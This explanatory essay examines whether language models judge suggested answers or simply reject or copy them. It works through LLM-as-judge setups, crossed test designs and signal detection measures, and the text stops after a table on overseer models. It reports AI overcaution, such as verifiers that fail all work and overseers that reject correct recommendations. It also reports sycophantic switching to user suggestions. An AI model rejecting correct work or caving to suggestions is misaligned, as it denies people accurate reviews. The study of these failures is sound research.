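# Does a language model judge a suggested answer or only reproduce one? What rejecting a wrong suggestion shows

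## A model is given a question and a suggested answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes a reply. Often the question comes with a suggested answer. A student pastes in a homework problem along with a friend's result, a programmer asks whether a colleague's fix will work, or one model passes its solution to another for review. The suggested answer, with or without its working, is called the candidate here. The model's verdict is its acceptance or rejection of the candidate, which it may state outright or imply by returning a different answer.

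A model can reject a wrong candidate without examining it. Suppose a user types "What is 17 × 24? A colleague got 418." A model that replies 408, the right answer, has rejected a wrong suggestion. But the same model would also have replied 408 to the question alone (its solo answer), so nothing in the output shows that 418 made any difference. The model could have reached 408 by ignoring the candidate, by working out the product and comparing the two, by finding something wrong with 418 itself, or by contradicting the colleague out of a habit learned in training.

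### From prompt to reply

All the program does is repeatedly predict the next word of a text, by assigning a probability to every possible word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". In its diagram, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, while "your" and "that" are less likely. The program picks a word, say "all", adds it to the text and predicts again. The most likely next word is now "the", at 0.77.

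Software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, before the model processes it. Numbers are split too, in ways that vary between models. If each digit is a separate token, 408 and 418 differ only at the second token, where the model chooses between 0 and 1.

The prompt is the text that the user supplies. Software usually puts the developer's standing instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation in front of it, and the model receives all of this text. The model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, which each layer recomputes and passes to the next. The numbers inside the network at any point are its internal state. Users never see these numbers, but researchers with access to the network can record them and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property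 from them.

After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a vocabulary of four words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between scores matter, and a token that scores 0.3 higher than another is about 1.35 times as probable. Logits are useful here because they can reveal an effect of the suggested answer that the reply does not show. A model might reply 408 with and without the colleague's remark, while the score for 1 as the second digit rises sharply once 418 is in the prompt.

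The program still has to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then produces the same reply each time. More commonly, the program picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. If the right digit has a probability of 0.9 and the program picks in proportion to the probabilities, it will write a wrong digit in about a tenth of its runs. A single reply of 408 is therefore weak evidence even of how the same model will answer the same prompt again.

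Each chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats until the network produces a special token that ends the reply. So the colleague's 418 is part of the input from which the network computes every token of its answer. It sits in the same string as the question, with no separate channel for suggestions. Depending on training, the suggestion may strongly influence the number the network writes or have hardly any effect, so the presence of 418 in the input doesn't show how much it affects the answer.

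A prompt does not change the network's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it computes. It changes only the context and the internal state, and both are gone when the conversation ends. The same network therefore answers the question with and without the suggested 418, so any systematic difference between the replies must come from the added words.

Developers train many current models to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. For 17 × 24, the trace might be "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". These tokens become part of the input, so the network computes the final answer from a text that contains both the suggested answer and the model's own working. The trace may also include a remark about the suggested answer, for instance that the colleague made an error of ten in the addition. The model generates this remark token by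 token, like the rest of its output, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the remark describes how the model reached its answer.

### Where people rely on the verdict

Using a capable large language model (LLM) to evaluate the outputs of other models, or its own, is called LLM-as-judge. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method is appealing because it can evaluate many outputs without human labelling and gives detailed reasons for its judgements.

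In review, a second model receives the question and the first model's full response, then writes the final answer. Coding agents, which are models that edit and run software, check each other's changes this way. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) traces the design to human customs such as peer review and second medical opinions, where people want a second perspective that is independent of the first. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes Critique, a feature of Microsoft's research tool for office workers. One model plans the research and drafts a report, and another reviews and refines the draft. The aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer has kept to that role. In the 17 × 24 example, a reviewer that returns 408 may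 have read the suggested 418 carefully and corrected it, or may have ignored it and worked out its own answer.

Developers also use verdicts to train models, turning each verdict into a number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train later versions of Claude. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a judge model receives a query, a response and a criterion, and outputs a single token, True or False. The model in training receives a preset reward for True and none for False.

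*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses a similar scheme for short factual questions. The model in training, called the student, gets a reward of 1 if a grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 if it replies "I don't know". The expected reward for answering equals the probability of acceptance, so answering gives a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever that probability exceeds one half. The student therefore learns to answer when it is probably right, provided the grader accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. If the grader instead accepts anything in a confident tone, the student has an incentive to sound confident whether or not it is right.

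Models also check their own drafts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a system for hard mathematical problems in which one agent writes a candidate proof and another referees it. The referee returns a summary, lists of critical errors and gaps, and some hints for repair, and the writing agent tries again. Models, like human authors, are inclined to accept their own proofs, so the designers start the referee afresh for every submission. They give it the proof and the references, but not the reasoning trace that led to the proof and made it look plausible. Without some such separation, the origin of a candidate can be unclear to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues noted in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a language model typically has no explicit way of knowing whether the tokens in its context are its own or came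 from a third party.

All these uses assume that the verdict depends on whether the suggested answer is correct. Anyone can test this assumption for 17 × 24 by working out the product by hand. In the cases that matter, people ask for a review because nobody knows the right answer, and a rejection is useful only to the extent that it depends on an actual mistake. A reviewer that works out every answer itself will give sound verdicts on two-digit products, but it may be much less useful for checking a proof it could not have written.

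### Verdict, answer or choice

Experimenters put the task to a model in three forms, and what counts as a rejection differs from one to the next.

In the simplest form, the model gives only a verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a collection of tests for models that judge computer code, defines the verdict as the model's output on a single prompt containing the task, the response to be judged and an instruction to judge it. In Kadavath and colleagues' version, the prompt gives a question and a "Proposed Answer", asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the letter should come. The experimenters then read the probabilities of the two letters before the model writes anything. For the sum, suppose the logit is 0.2 for A and 1.4 for B. Counting only these two letters, the probability of True is about 0.23. If the experimenter accepts only answers above 0.5, the model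 has rejected 418.

The experimenter chooses that cut-off. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* starts from 0.5 and, in some runs, raises the cut-off until the judge accepts only 50% or 35% of the answers that the student gave before training. This increases the number of rejections even though the judge and the answers stay the same. An experimenter also cannot tell from a verdict alone whether the model worked out 408, because the number need not appear in the output. With only two possible verdicts, a coin flip would reject half of all wrong candidates. Some judges receive the correct answer along with the candidate. They only have to compare the two, so their success is weak evidence that they could have found the error unaided.

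The model may instead return a final answer of its own, as in review and the 17 × 24 example. Zhang and Shrestha tell the reviewing model that the proposed solution may be correct or incorrect, and instruct it to keep a correct solution and correct a faulty one. Either way, it must write out a complete solution, and the answer at the end is the one that counts. The verdict is inferred from that answer. In the example, a reviewer that returns 418 has accepted the candidate, and a reviewer that returns anything else has rejected it. A model can therefore rightly reject a wrong candidate and still be wrong, for instance by returning 398. If the grading program cannot extract an answer from the reviewer's text, the first model's answer stands, so a garbled reply counts as an acceptance. Zhang and Shrestha also have both models answer every question alone, so that each reviewed answer can be compared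 with a solo one.

In the remaining form, the model picks among several candidates. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives a judge two solutions at once and lets it choose either one or state no preference, since both may be right or both wrong. Judges tend to favour a solution because of its position in the prompt, so the experimenters ask again with the order reversed and keep the preference only if the two replies agree. Otherwise, they choose at random.

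Choosing between two answers requires less of a model than judging one answer alone. A model offered both 408 and 418 only has to rank one above the other, which it can do without firmly judging either. Kadavath and colleagues drew this distinction when they moved from multiple-choice questions to single proposed answers, because they wanted to know whether a model could tell that an option was correct without seeing the others. A model that prefers 408 to 418 might still have accepted 418 if it had not been shown 408.

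## What would count as judging the answer

Let q be the question, c the candidate and y the model's final answer. P(y | q, c) is the probability that the model returns y when the prompt contains both the question and the candidate. P(y | q) is the probability when the prompt contains only the question, so it describes the model's solo answers. For example, suppose that a model asked only for 17 × 24 replies 408 in 90% of runs, 418 in 4% and some other number in 6%.

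### Ways to return something other than 418

A model ignores the candidate if P(y | q, c) = P(y | q) for every candidate and every answer. The colleague's remark then makes no difference to the answer. The model returns something other than 418 in 96% of runs when the colleague suggests 418, and it returns 408 in 90% of runs when the colleague suggests 408. An experimenter who infers verdicts from final answers will take this model for a good judge, although only the experimenter has compared the answers with the suggestions. If the model has to state a verdict and ignores the candidate there too, it must reject 408 as often as it rejects 418.

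In re-solving, the model works out its own answer s, with the same probabilities as its solo answers, and accepts the candidate c only if s = c. Its stated verdicts are good: it rejects 418 in 96% of runs and 408 in only 10%. But its final answer is s whether or not s matches c, so someone who sees only final answers cannot tell re-solving from ignoring the candidate. The two can be distinguished if a mismatch makes the model try again. Suppose it makes one more attempt, independent of the first, and returns the result. It will then return 408 in 99% of runs when the colleague suggests 408, and in about 86% when the colleague suggests 418.

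The model checks the candidate by testing whether it meets some condition that every right answer to q must meet, and rejects it if it doesn't. The model doesn't need a full answer of its own to do this. If the colleague's working ends with "340 + 68 = 418", the model can find the mistake by redoing that one addition.

The remaining ways are easiest to define using r(q, c), the probability that the model rejects candidate c for question q. A model rejects by habit if r is high for every candidate. This probability may be the same for all questions or higher for some kinds, such as arithmetic. Such a model rejects 418, but it also rejects 408, and if it must then supply an answer, it has to give a different one, such as 398.

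A model reacts to the candidate's surface if r depends only on c and its wording. Such a model might reject "418, I guess" and accept "418, I double-checked". A model that rejects 9,000,000 because long numbers tend to be wrong is also reacting to the surface, but one that rejects it because the product of two two-digit numbers can't exceed 9,801 has made a crude check.

Judging requires that the verdict depend on the relation between q and c, not on either alone. The number 418 is wrong for 17 × 24 but right for 19 × 22, and 408 is the other way round. A model that judges should therefore satisfy

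r(17 × 24, 418) + r(19 × 22, 408) > r(17 × 24, 408) + r(19 × 22, 418).

Each side contains each question once and each number once. If r were just a term for the question plus a term for the candidate, as it might be in a model that is less likely to accept a candidate when the question is hard or the number looks odd, the two sides would be equal. The experiments in the next section, which cross questions with candidates, rely on this.

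Copying is the opposite failure. The model returns c because c was in the prompt, so P(y = c | q, c) is close to 1 for any candidate. Anchoring is a milder form, in which showing a candidate makes the model more likely to return it, whether or not it is right. A model can reject a wrong suggestion in most runs and still be anchored by it. If the colleague's remark raises the share of runs that return 418 from 4% to 30%, the model still rejects 418 in 70% of runs, but the error is more than seven times as common.

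### Casting out nines

A model, or anyone else, could reject 418 as the answer to 17 × 24 without knowing the right answer. One way is to add up the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit remains. This gives 8 for 17 and 6 for 24. Their product is 48, which reduces to 12 and then to 3, so the right answer must also reduce to 3. But 418 reduces to 13 and then to 4, so it must be wrong. The method works because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder.

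The same check accepts 498, which is 90 too high, because its digits add up to 21 and then to 3. On average, one in nine wrong numbers passes. The check always catches an error of one in a single digit but never catches swapped digits, so it also accepts 480. A model that used only this check would do well at catching colleagues' carrying mistakes but would miss digits they swapped while typing. A model that accepts 498 may therefore still have tested it with a real but incomplete check.

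### What happens when the candidate changes

Suppose a model has seen 418 and returned 408. An experimenter can run the prompt again without the candidate, with 408 in its place, or with another wrong number that looks as plausible as 418, such as 398. The table gives the predictions for a model that can usually do the sum. (A copying model would have returned 418 in the first place.)

| Way | Candidate removed | Replaced by the correct 408 | Replaced by the wrong 398 |
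|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Returns 408 | Returns 408; any stated verdict is the same as for 418 | Returns 408; any stated verdict is the same as for 418 |
| Re-solving | Returns 408 | Accepts, returns 408 | Rejects, returns 408 |
| Checking | Has nothing to check and must solve the sum | Accepts, returns 408 | Rejects if the check covers this error (casting out nines does) |
| Rejecting by habit | Returns 408 | Rejects, returns another number | Rejects |
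| Reacting to the surface | Returns 408 | Rejects if the wording is unchanged | Rejects if the wording is unchanged |
| Copying | Returns 408 | Returns 408 | Returns 398 |

Removing the candidate reveals little on an easy sum, because the answer is 408 in every row. It reveals more when the model cannot solve the question alone. If the model still rejects wrong candidates and accepts right ones, it is neither ignoring them nor re-solving the question. Replacing the candidate with the correct answer exposes rejections that come from habit or from a reaction to surface features. An experimenter who sees only final answers cannot use any column to tell ignoring from re-solving. Each entry also needs many runs, because models pick their words partly at random.

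The wrong replacement has to be as plausible as the original. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a text from several options. It was always right when the wrong summaries were far from the topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. A model can dismiss an off-topic summary without checking its claims, so a test with only off-topic wrong options gives almost no evidence of whether the model checks answers.

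### The right verdicts across cases

Even if a model behaves as the table predicts for checking or re-solving, people dispute whether it "genuinely" judges the candidate. One view, which may be called the pattern view, is that it does, because judging consists in giving the right verdicts across cases, whatever happens inside the model. People who rely on a reviewer want it to catch mistakes and leave correct work alone, and they can test for both. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued along these lines about animals, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. He asked what an animal that inherits a perfectly reliable mechanism for forming beliefs would gain from a further justification that the mechanism is reliable.

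Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, published in 1981, is close to the pattern view. Melchior (2020), in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, sets out the version that takes methods into account. A person knows a proposition p by a method M if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p by way of M.
3. If p were false and the person used M to settle the matter, M would not lead them to believe p.
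4. If p were true and the person used M to settle the matter, M would lead them to believe p.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. Here, p is "418 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24", and a rejection stands in for the belief. Sensitivity then means that the model would not have rejected 418 if 418 had been right. A model that rejects suggestions out of habit seems to lack sensitivity.

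But 17 × 24 could not have been 418. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, a statement of the form "if p were false, ..." is automatically true when p cannot be false. Every rejection of 418 is then sensitive, including one made by habit. Nozick therefore dropped sensitivity for necessary truths and kept adherence. Adherence rules out guessers, who could easily have guessed something else, but it doesn't rule out Melchior's counterexample, Damien, who belongs to a cult that teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. Damien therefore correctly believes that 352 + 314 = 666, and would believe it every time, so adherence holds and Damien knows the sum by Nozick's conditions. A model that rejects every suggestion would also meet those conditions when it rejects 418.

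The natural fix is to vary the question and the candidate while keeping the arithmetic fixed. Duncan Pritchard made a similar change to a related condition called safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. He considers all the beliefs a method produces, so someone who settles 5 + 7 by tossing a coin fails the condition even when the coin lands on 12. Damien fails it too, because his method would give the wrong answer for almost any other sum. Melchior replies with the example of René, who in 1950 believes Fermat's last theorem because a cult document lists it without proof. Everything else in the document happens to be true as well, so his method never produces a false belief. The equivalent for a model is a test in which every candidate is wrong, since a model that always rejects candidates would get a perfect score.

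Melchior's own solution is to let impossible circumstances count, so that one can ask what the method would have indicated if 418 had been right. *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (Melchior, 2022) uses sensitivity to define checking in a wider sense than the one used here, covering any method that someone deliberately uses to settle a question. Re-solving the problem would qualify. Random methods would not, nor would methods that always give the wrong indication or "monotonous" ones that give the same indication whatever the truth. A coin flip and a fixed habit both reject wrong and correct candidates at equal rates, and a method that always gives the wrong indication rejects correct ones more often. A model passes only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong candidates than of the correct ones.

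A model can meet that standard by luck, as a variant of a thought experiment by Alvin Goldman suggests. Henry drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. In Saul Kripke's variant, the fakes are all green and the real barns all red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is now sensitive, since no fake could have produced it. But he has no idea that the colour matters, and few people would say he knows that a red barn is there. Test sets can have the same flaw. If a weaker model wrote all the wrong candidates and happened to format its numbers differently, a judge that reacts only to formatting will have an excellent pattern of verdicts until someone changes the format. A defender of the pattern view can fairly reply that the test should have included more cases, but it is hard to choose which cases would be enough without some idea of how the model reaches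 its verdicts.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, mainly because it implies that people know they have hands but don't know that they aren't handless victims of a deceiving demon. Melchior accepts that sensitivity is probably not necessary for knowing but argues that it is necessary for checking, which is the claim that matters for testing reviewers.

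### The right process

On the process view, a model must reach the right verdicts in a suitable way. The best-known argument for a view of this kind is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is about intelligence in general. Block imagines all the conversations two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so a large team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After each later sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. Its replies would be sensible for the full hour whatever anyone typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

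Block's rough estimate is 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. But anyone could build such a machine for two-digit products. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 10,000 candidate answers from 0 to 9,999, which makes 81 million combinations. With one bit to mark each combination right or wrong, the table fits into about ten megabytes. It would classify every answer correctly and pass every test in this section. Yet it does no arithmetic when it rejects 418, because whoever filled in the table did the arithmetic beforehand.

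Another of Block's examples is closer to reviewing an answer. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Both games are brilliant, but the skill in Jones's play is the grandmasters'. A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt is in a similar position.

The difficulty for the process view is specifying which processes are suitable. Block rules out looking answers up but doesn't require all intelligent beings to work alike, since it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent merely for thinking differently. Block says the lookup machine lacks a "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but regrets being unable to say more. This is little help in deciding whether a model judges sums properly. Multiplying out, casting out nines and dividing 418 by 17 are quite different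 processes, and all seem acceptable. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, denies that the inner process is the issue and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence.

How much a tester should worry about the lookup machine depends on the questions. Nobody can store verdicts on proofs that haven't been written yet, so good verdicts on many new proofs would rule out a table from behaviour alone. They would not rule out the possibility that the model relies on a surface cue. The process view is useful here because it gives experimenters a reason to look inside the model when two explanations predict the same verdicts.

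### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes language models as performing "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns stored records exactly, whereas a language model only reconstructs likely text, which allows new combinations but guarantees nothing about them. On this description, a model could write "No, it's 408" simply because such text tends to follow a wrong sum.

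People often expect models to be better at checking solutions than at finding them, because for many problems checking takes less computation. Kambhampati objects that this difference matters only for a system that actually carries out the computation, not for one that retrieves an answer. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) make the same objection in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* and test it on plans. A later section covers their experiments.

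The group's best evidence comes from renaming the actions and objects in Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers replaced the names with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged and makes no difference to ordinary planning software. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best conventional language model solved 62.6% of 600 ordinary puzzles, but none reached 5% on the renamed ones. It is hard to see why the names would matter so much if these models were working from the rules of the puzzle.

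The same work also contains the strongest evidence against the view, or at least its original form. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to produce reasoning traces, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It still solved 37.3% when the names were newly generated random strings, which it could not have seen in training. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 seems to be an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier models, which they described as approximate retrievers.

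They also gave o1-preview puzzles that had no solution. It recognised 27% of 100 such puzzles with ordinary names and never called a solvable one impossible. With random names, it recognised 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Its rejections were therefore rare but trustworthy with ordinary names, and with random names they were not much better than a habit of rejecting puzzles whether or not they could be solved. The same model can apparently judge a puzzle or reject it out of habit, depending on the prompt. Far more capable models have since replaced o1-preview, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models plan, but comparing the rates of correct and mistaken rejections is still a good way to interpret a rejection.

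The group has since changed its description again. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) explain the newer models by their training. A model writes a trace and an answer, a separate program checks the answer, and training makes answers that pass more likely. In effect, this builds the program's verdicts into the model's parameters. A model trained this way might avoid wrong answers without testing anything when it replies, and they warn against reading its trace as a record of how it reached its answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a more generous view, holding that reasoning models have shown earlier assumptions about machine reasoning to be more fragile than people thought.

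"Retrieval" can also be defined so broadly that it no longer distinguishes judging an answer from reproducing one. People who check a product by casting out nines retrieve 8 × 6 = 48 from memory, and they learned the procedure from someone else. If a model learned a procedure from its training text and applies it to numbers it has never seen together, one may call that retrieval, but its verdict still depends on the relation between the question and the suggested answer. The retrieval view does make a useful prediction, that verdicts will get worse when only the wording changes, and experimenters can test this on any model.

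### Does re-solving count?

On the pattern view, re-solving clearly counts as judging, because the stated verdict changes correctly when the candidate changes from 418 to 408. Teachers who work out a sum before marking it do the same thing, and that still counts as marking.

A re-solver, by contrast, works out the question itself and uses the candidate only for the comparison at the end, so the colleague's working toward 418 has no effect. One test is to change the colleague's answer to 408 but have the working say that 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, two errors that cancel out. A re-solver accepts the answer, while a model that checks the steps objects to them. A re-solver's verdict also contains no information beyond its solo answer, a limit that a later section examines.

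The line between checking an answer and working it out is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The right answer to 17 × 24 must end in 8, because 7 × 4 = 28. It must lie between 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 25 = 425. Casting out nines shows that it must also leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 9. Many wrong numbers meet any one of these conditions, but only 408 meets all three. Someone who applied all three to 418 would only be checking it, but would have enough information to work out the right answer.

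A re-solver can therefore reasonably be said to judge the candidate's final answer but not its working. For a two-digit product, that is usually enough. In a proof, however, the claim is known from the start and the candidate is all working, so there may be no final answer to compare. A reviewer that only writes its own proof has not reviewed the one it was given.

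## Telling judgement from a habit of disagreeing

On a test made only of wrong suggestions, a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score and beats a careful model that misses a few subtle errors.

For *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs that check the work of AI agents and return PASS or FAIL. Some of the programs showed this habit, returning FAIL on every test case of their task, whether the work was right or wrong. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 programs did this, depending on the condition, and they accounted for more than 93% of all rejections of correct work. These programs score zero on the benchmark, which weights correct and faulty cases equally. The section on probes describes a small model with the opposite habit of answering YES to everything.

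### Correct suggestions as controls

An experimenter who mixes in correct candidates can measure two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the model accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. A low false acceptance rate doesn't show good judgement on its own, because a model that always replies "wrong" has a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, includes a milder case in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

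Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, have often counted only the times a model gives up a correct answer when the user challenges it. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on this measure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts how often a model corrects a wrong answer after a challenge. In its results, the trade-off between keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it answers.

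Training against sycophancy can produce a habit of disagreeing. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had initially got wrong. A simulated user suggested the right answer and added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

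The same doubt applies to recent frontier models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added a suggested answer to factual questions and counted how often models switched to it. The model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still switched only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. These averages combine correct and wrong suggestions, so they measure how readily each model switches, and Opus 5's lower rates don't show that it is better at judging when to switch.

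Opus 5 might be more confident in its own answers. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without an instruction to resist the user's opinions. The instruction mentioned only the user, but it made models less likely to follow either the user or the trustworthy source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

### Crossing questions with answers

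Including correct suggestions as controls is not enough if a suggestion itself reveals whether it is right. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models, which score solutions so that developers can pick the best of several attempts. When the researchers deleted the question, the picks were almost as good: with 16 attempts per problem, the average result fell by 0.4 points to 66.1. A faulty solution often contradicts itself, as "340 + 68 = 418" does, and a judge can notice that without knowing the problem.

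When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions instead, the picks got much worse. In one setting, the average fell to 24.0, below the baseline of 24.8. So the question did affect the scores when it was present. Deleting it showed only that the judge could do without it on these solutions, so a test built from them would be weak evidence of whether the judge had compared question and answer.

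The crossed design behind the earlier inequality removes this shortcut, because each number is right once and wrong once.

| | Candidate 408 | Candidate 418 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | Correct | Wrong |
| 19 × 22 | Wrong | Correct |

A model gives the right verdict in two of the four cells if it rejects every answer, rejects 418 wherever it appears, or rejects every answer to 17 × 24. Only a model whose verdict depends on how the question and answer are paired can get all four right. The design also works with full solutions. A derivation of 19 × 22 = 418 can be free of errors and still be the wrong answer to 17 × 24.

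Rejection rates from a crossed test can mislead when they come close to 100%. Suppose a model tends to reject any answer to 17 × 24 because the multiplication is hard, and tends to reject 408 after any question because the number looks odd. It rejects 50% of the time when neither is in the prompt, 98% of the time when one is, and nearly always when both are. Each wrong pairing contains one of the two, while the correct pairings contain both or neither. The model therefore rejects 98% of the wrong candidates and about 75% of the correct ones, although it never relates the number to the question. The gap arises because a rate cannot exceed 100%, so the second feature can barely raise a rate that is already 98%. Logits have no such ceiling, so experimenters with access to them should compare the logits for rejecting instead.

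In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a large crossed test of a related task, deciding whether an action is warranted. One set of four questions combines a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, and the model has to judge whether using the device is wise. Each device is right in one room and wrong in the other, and all four questions require the same two facts, what the device does and what the room needs. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on the wording of some questions, and it did no better than chance on situations and tools it had not seen.

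They also compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". If a model ignores the state of the room, "Yes" has the same advantage over "No" in both rooms. A model that takes the room into account but is too ready to act may also answer "Yes" in both, but the advantage is larger in the room where the device helps.

### Discrimination and threshold

A model that rejects suggested answers too readily has a different fault from one that cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures the two separately. It assumes that each suggested answer gives the model some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and overlap with those for right answers. The model rejects an answer when the evidence exceeds its decision threshold. Its discrimination is the distance between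 the amounts of evidence for wrong and right answers.

The simplest version assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Measure evidence in units of that spread and put zero halfway between the two averages. Correct candidates then average −d′/2, wrong ones average d′/2, and the threshold lies at c. Let H be the share of wrong candidates that the model rejects (its hits) and F its false rejection rate. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

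H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The function z reverses Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.645. Applying z to both equations, then subtracting or adding them, gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

A model that rejects wrong and correct candidates equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the model rejects on slight evidence, and a positive c means it needs stronger evidence.

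| | Rejects wrong (H) | Rejects correct (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious model | 95% | 90% | 1.645 | 1.282 | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| Selective model | 70% | 5% | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

The suspicious model catches more errors but judges far worse. If it were lenient enough to reject only 5% of correct candidates, it would catch just 10% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% for the selective model. If the selective model were strict enough to reject 90% of correct candidates, it would catch almost every error. H and F don't depend on the share of candidates that are wrong, but that share affects how much to trust a rejection in practice, as a later section explains.

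Real models show a similar contrast. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models look for errors in step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Ministral-3-14B reported an error in 96.9% of the faulty solutions and Qwen3.6-27B in 90.8%. But Ministral also reported an error in 69.1% of the correct solutions, compared with 18.5% for Qwen. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for Ministral and 2.2 for Qwen. The researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found 41 baseless, including one where Ministral called a calculation correct but objected to its "unit isolation".

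A high d′ rules out a mere habit of rejecting, but the model could still be re-solving the problem, checking the suggested answer, or relying on a surface cue that happens to separate the wrong candidates from the correct ones in the test.

### Overseers that reject correct work

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Beyond Accuracy* to study models that oversee other models' work. In one of their 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and a modest bill. An assistant recommends a restaurant. The overseer sees the recommendation, the other options and some customer reviews, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The recommendation met every requirement in half of the trials and violated exactly one in the other half, where a review always revealed the violation.

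The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. They gave either no account, a four-step summary, or a detailed walk-through that reported checking each requirement. A fourth version added a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the restaurant violated that requirement, so the claim was false. They also varied whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. Five overseers judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable verdicts. The table shows the pooled results for reviews without labels.

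| Account shown | Rejects wrong | Rejects correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walk-through | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walk-through with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

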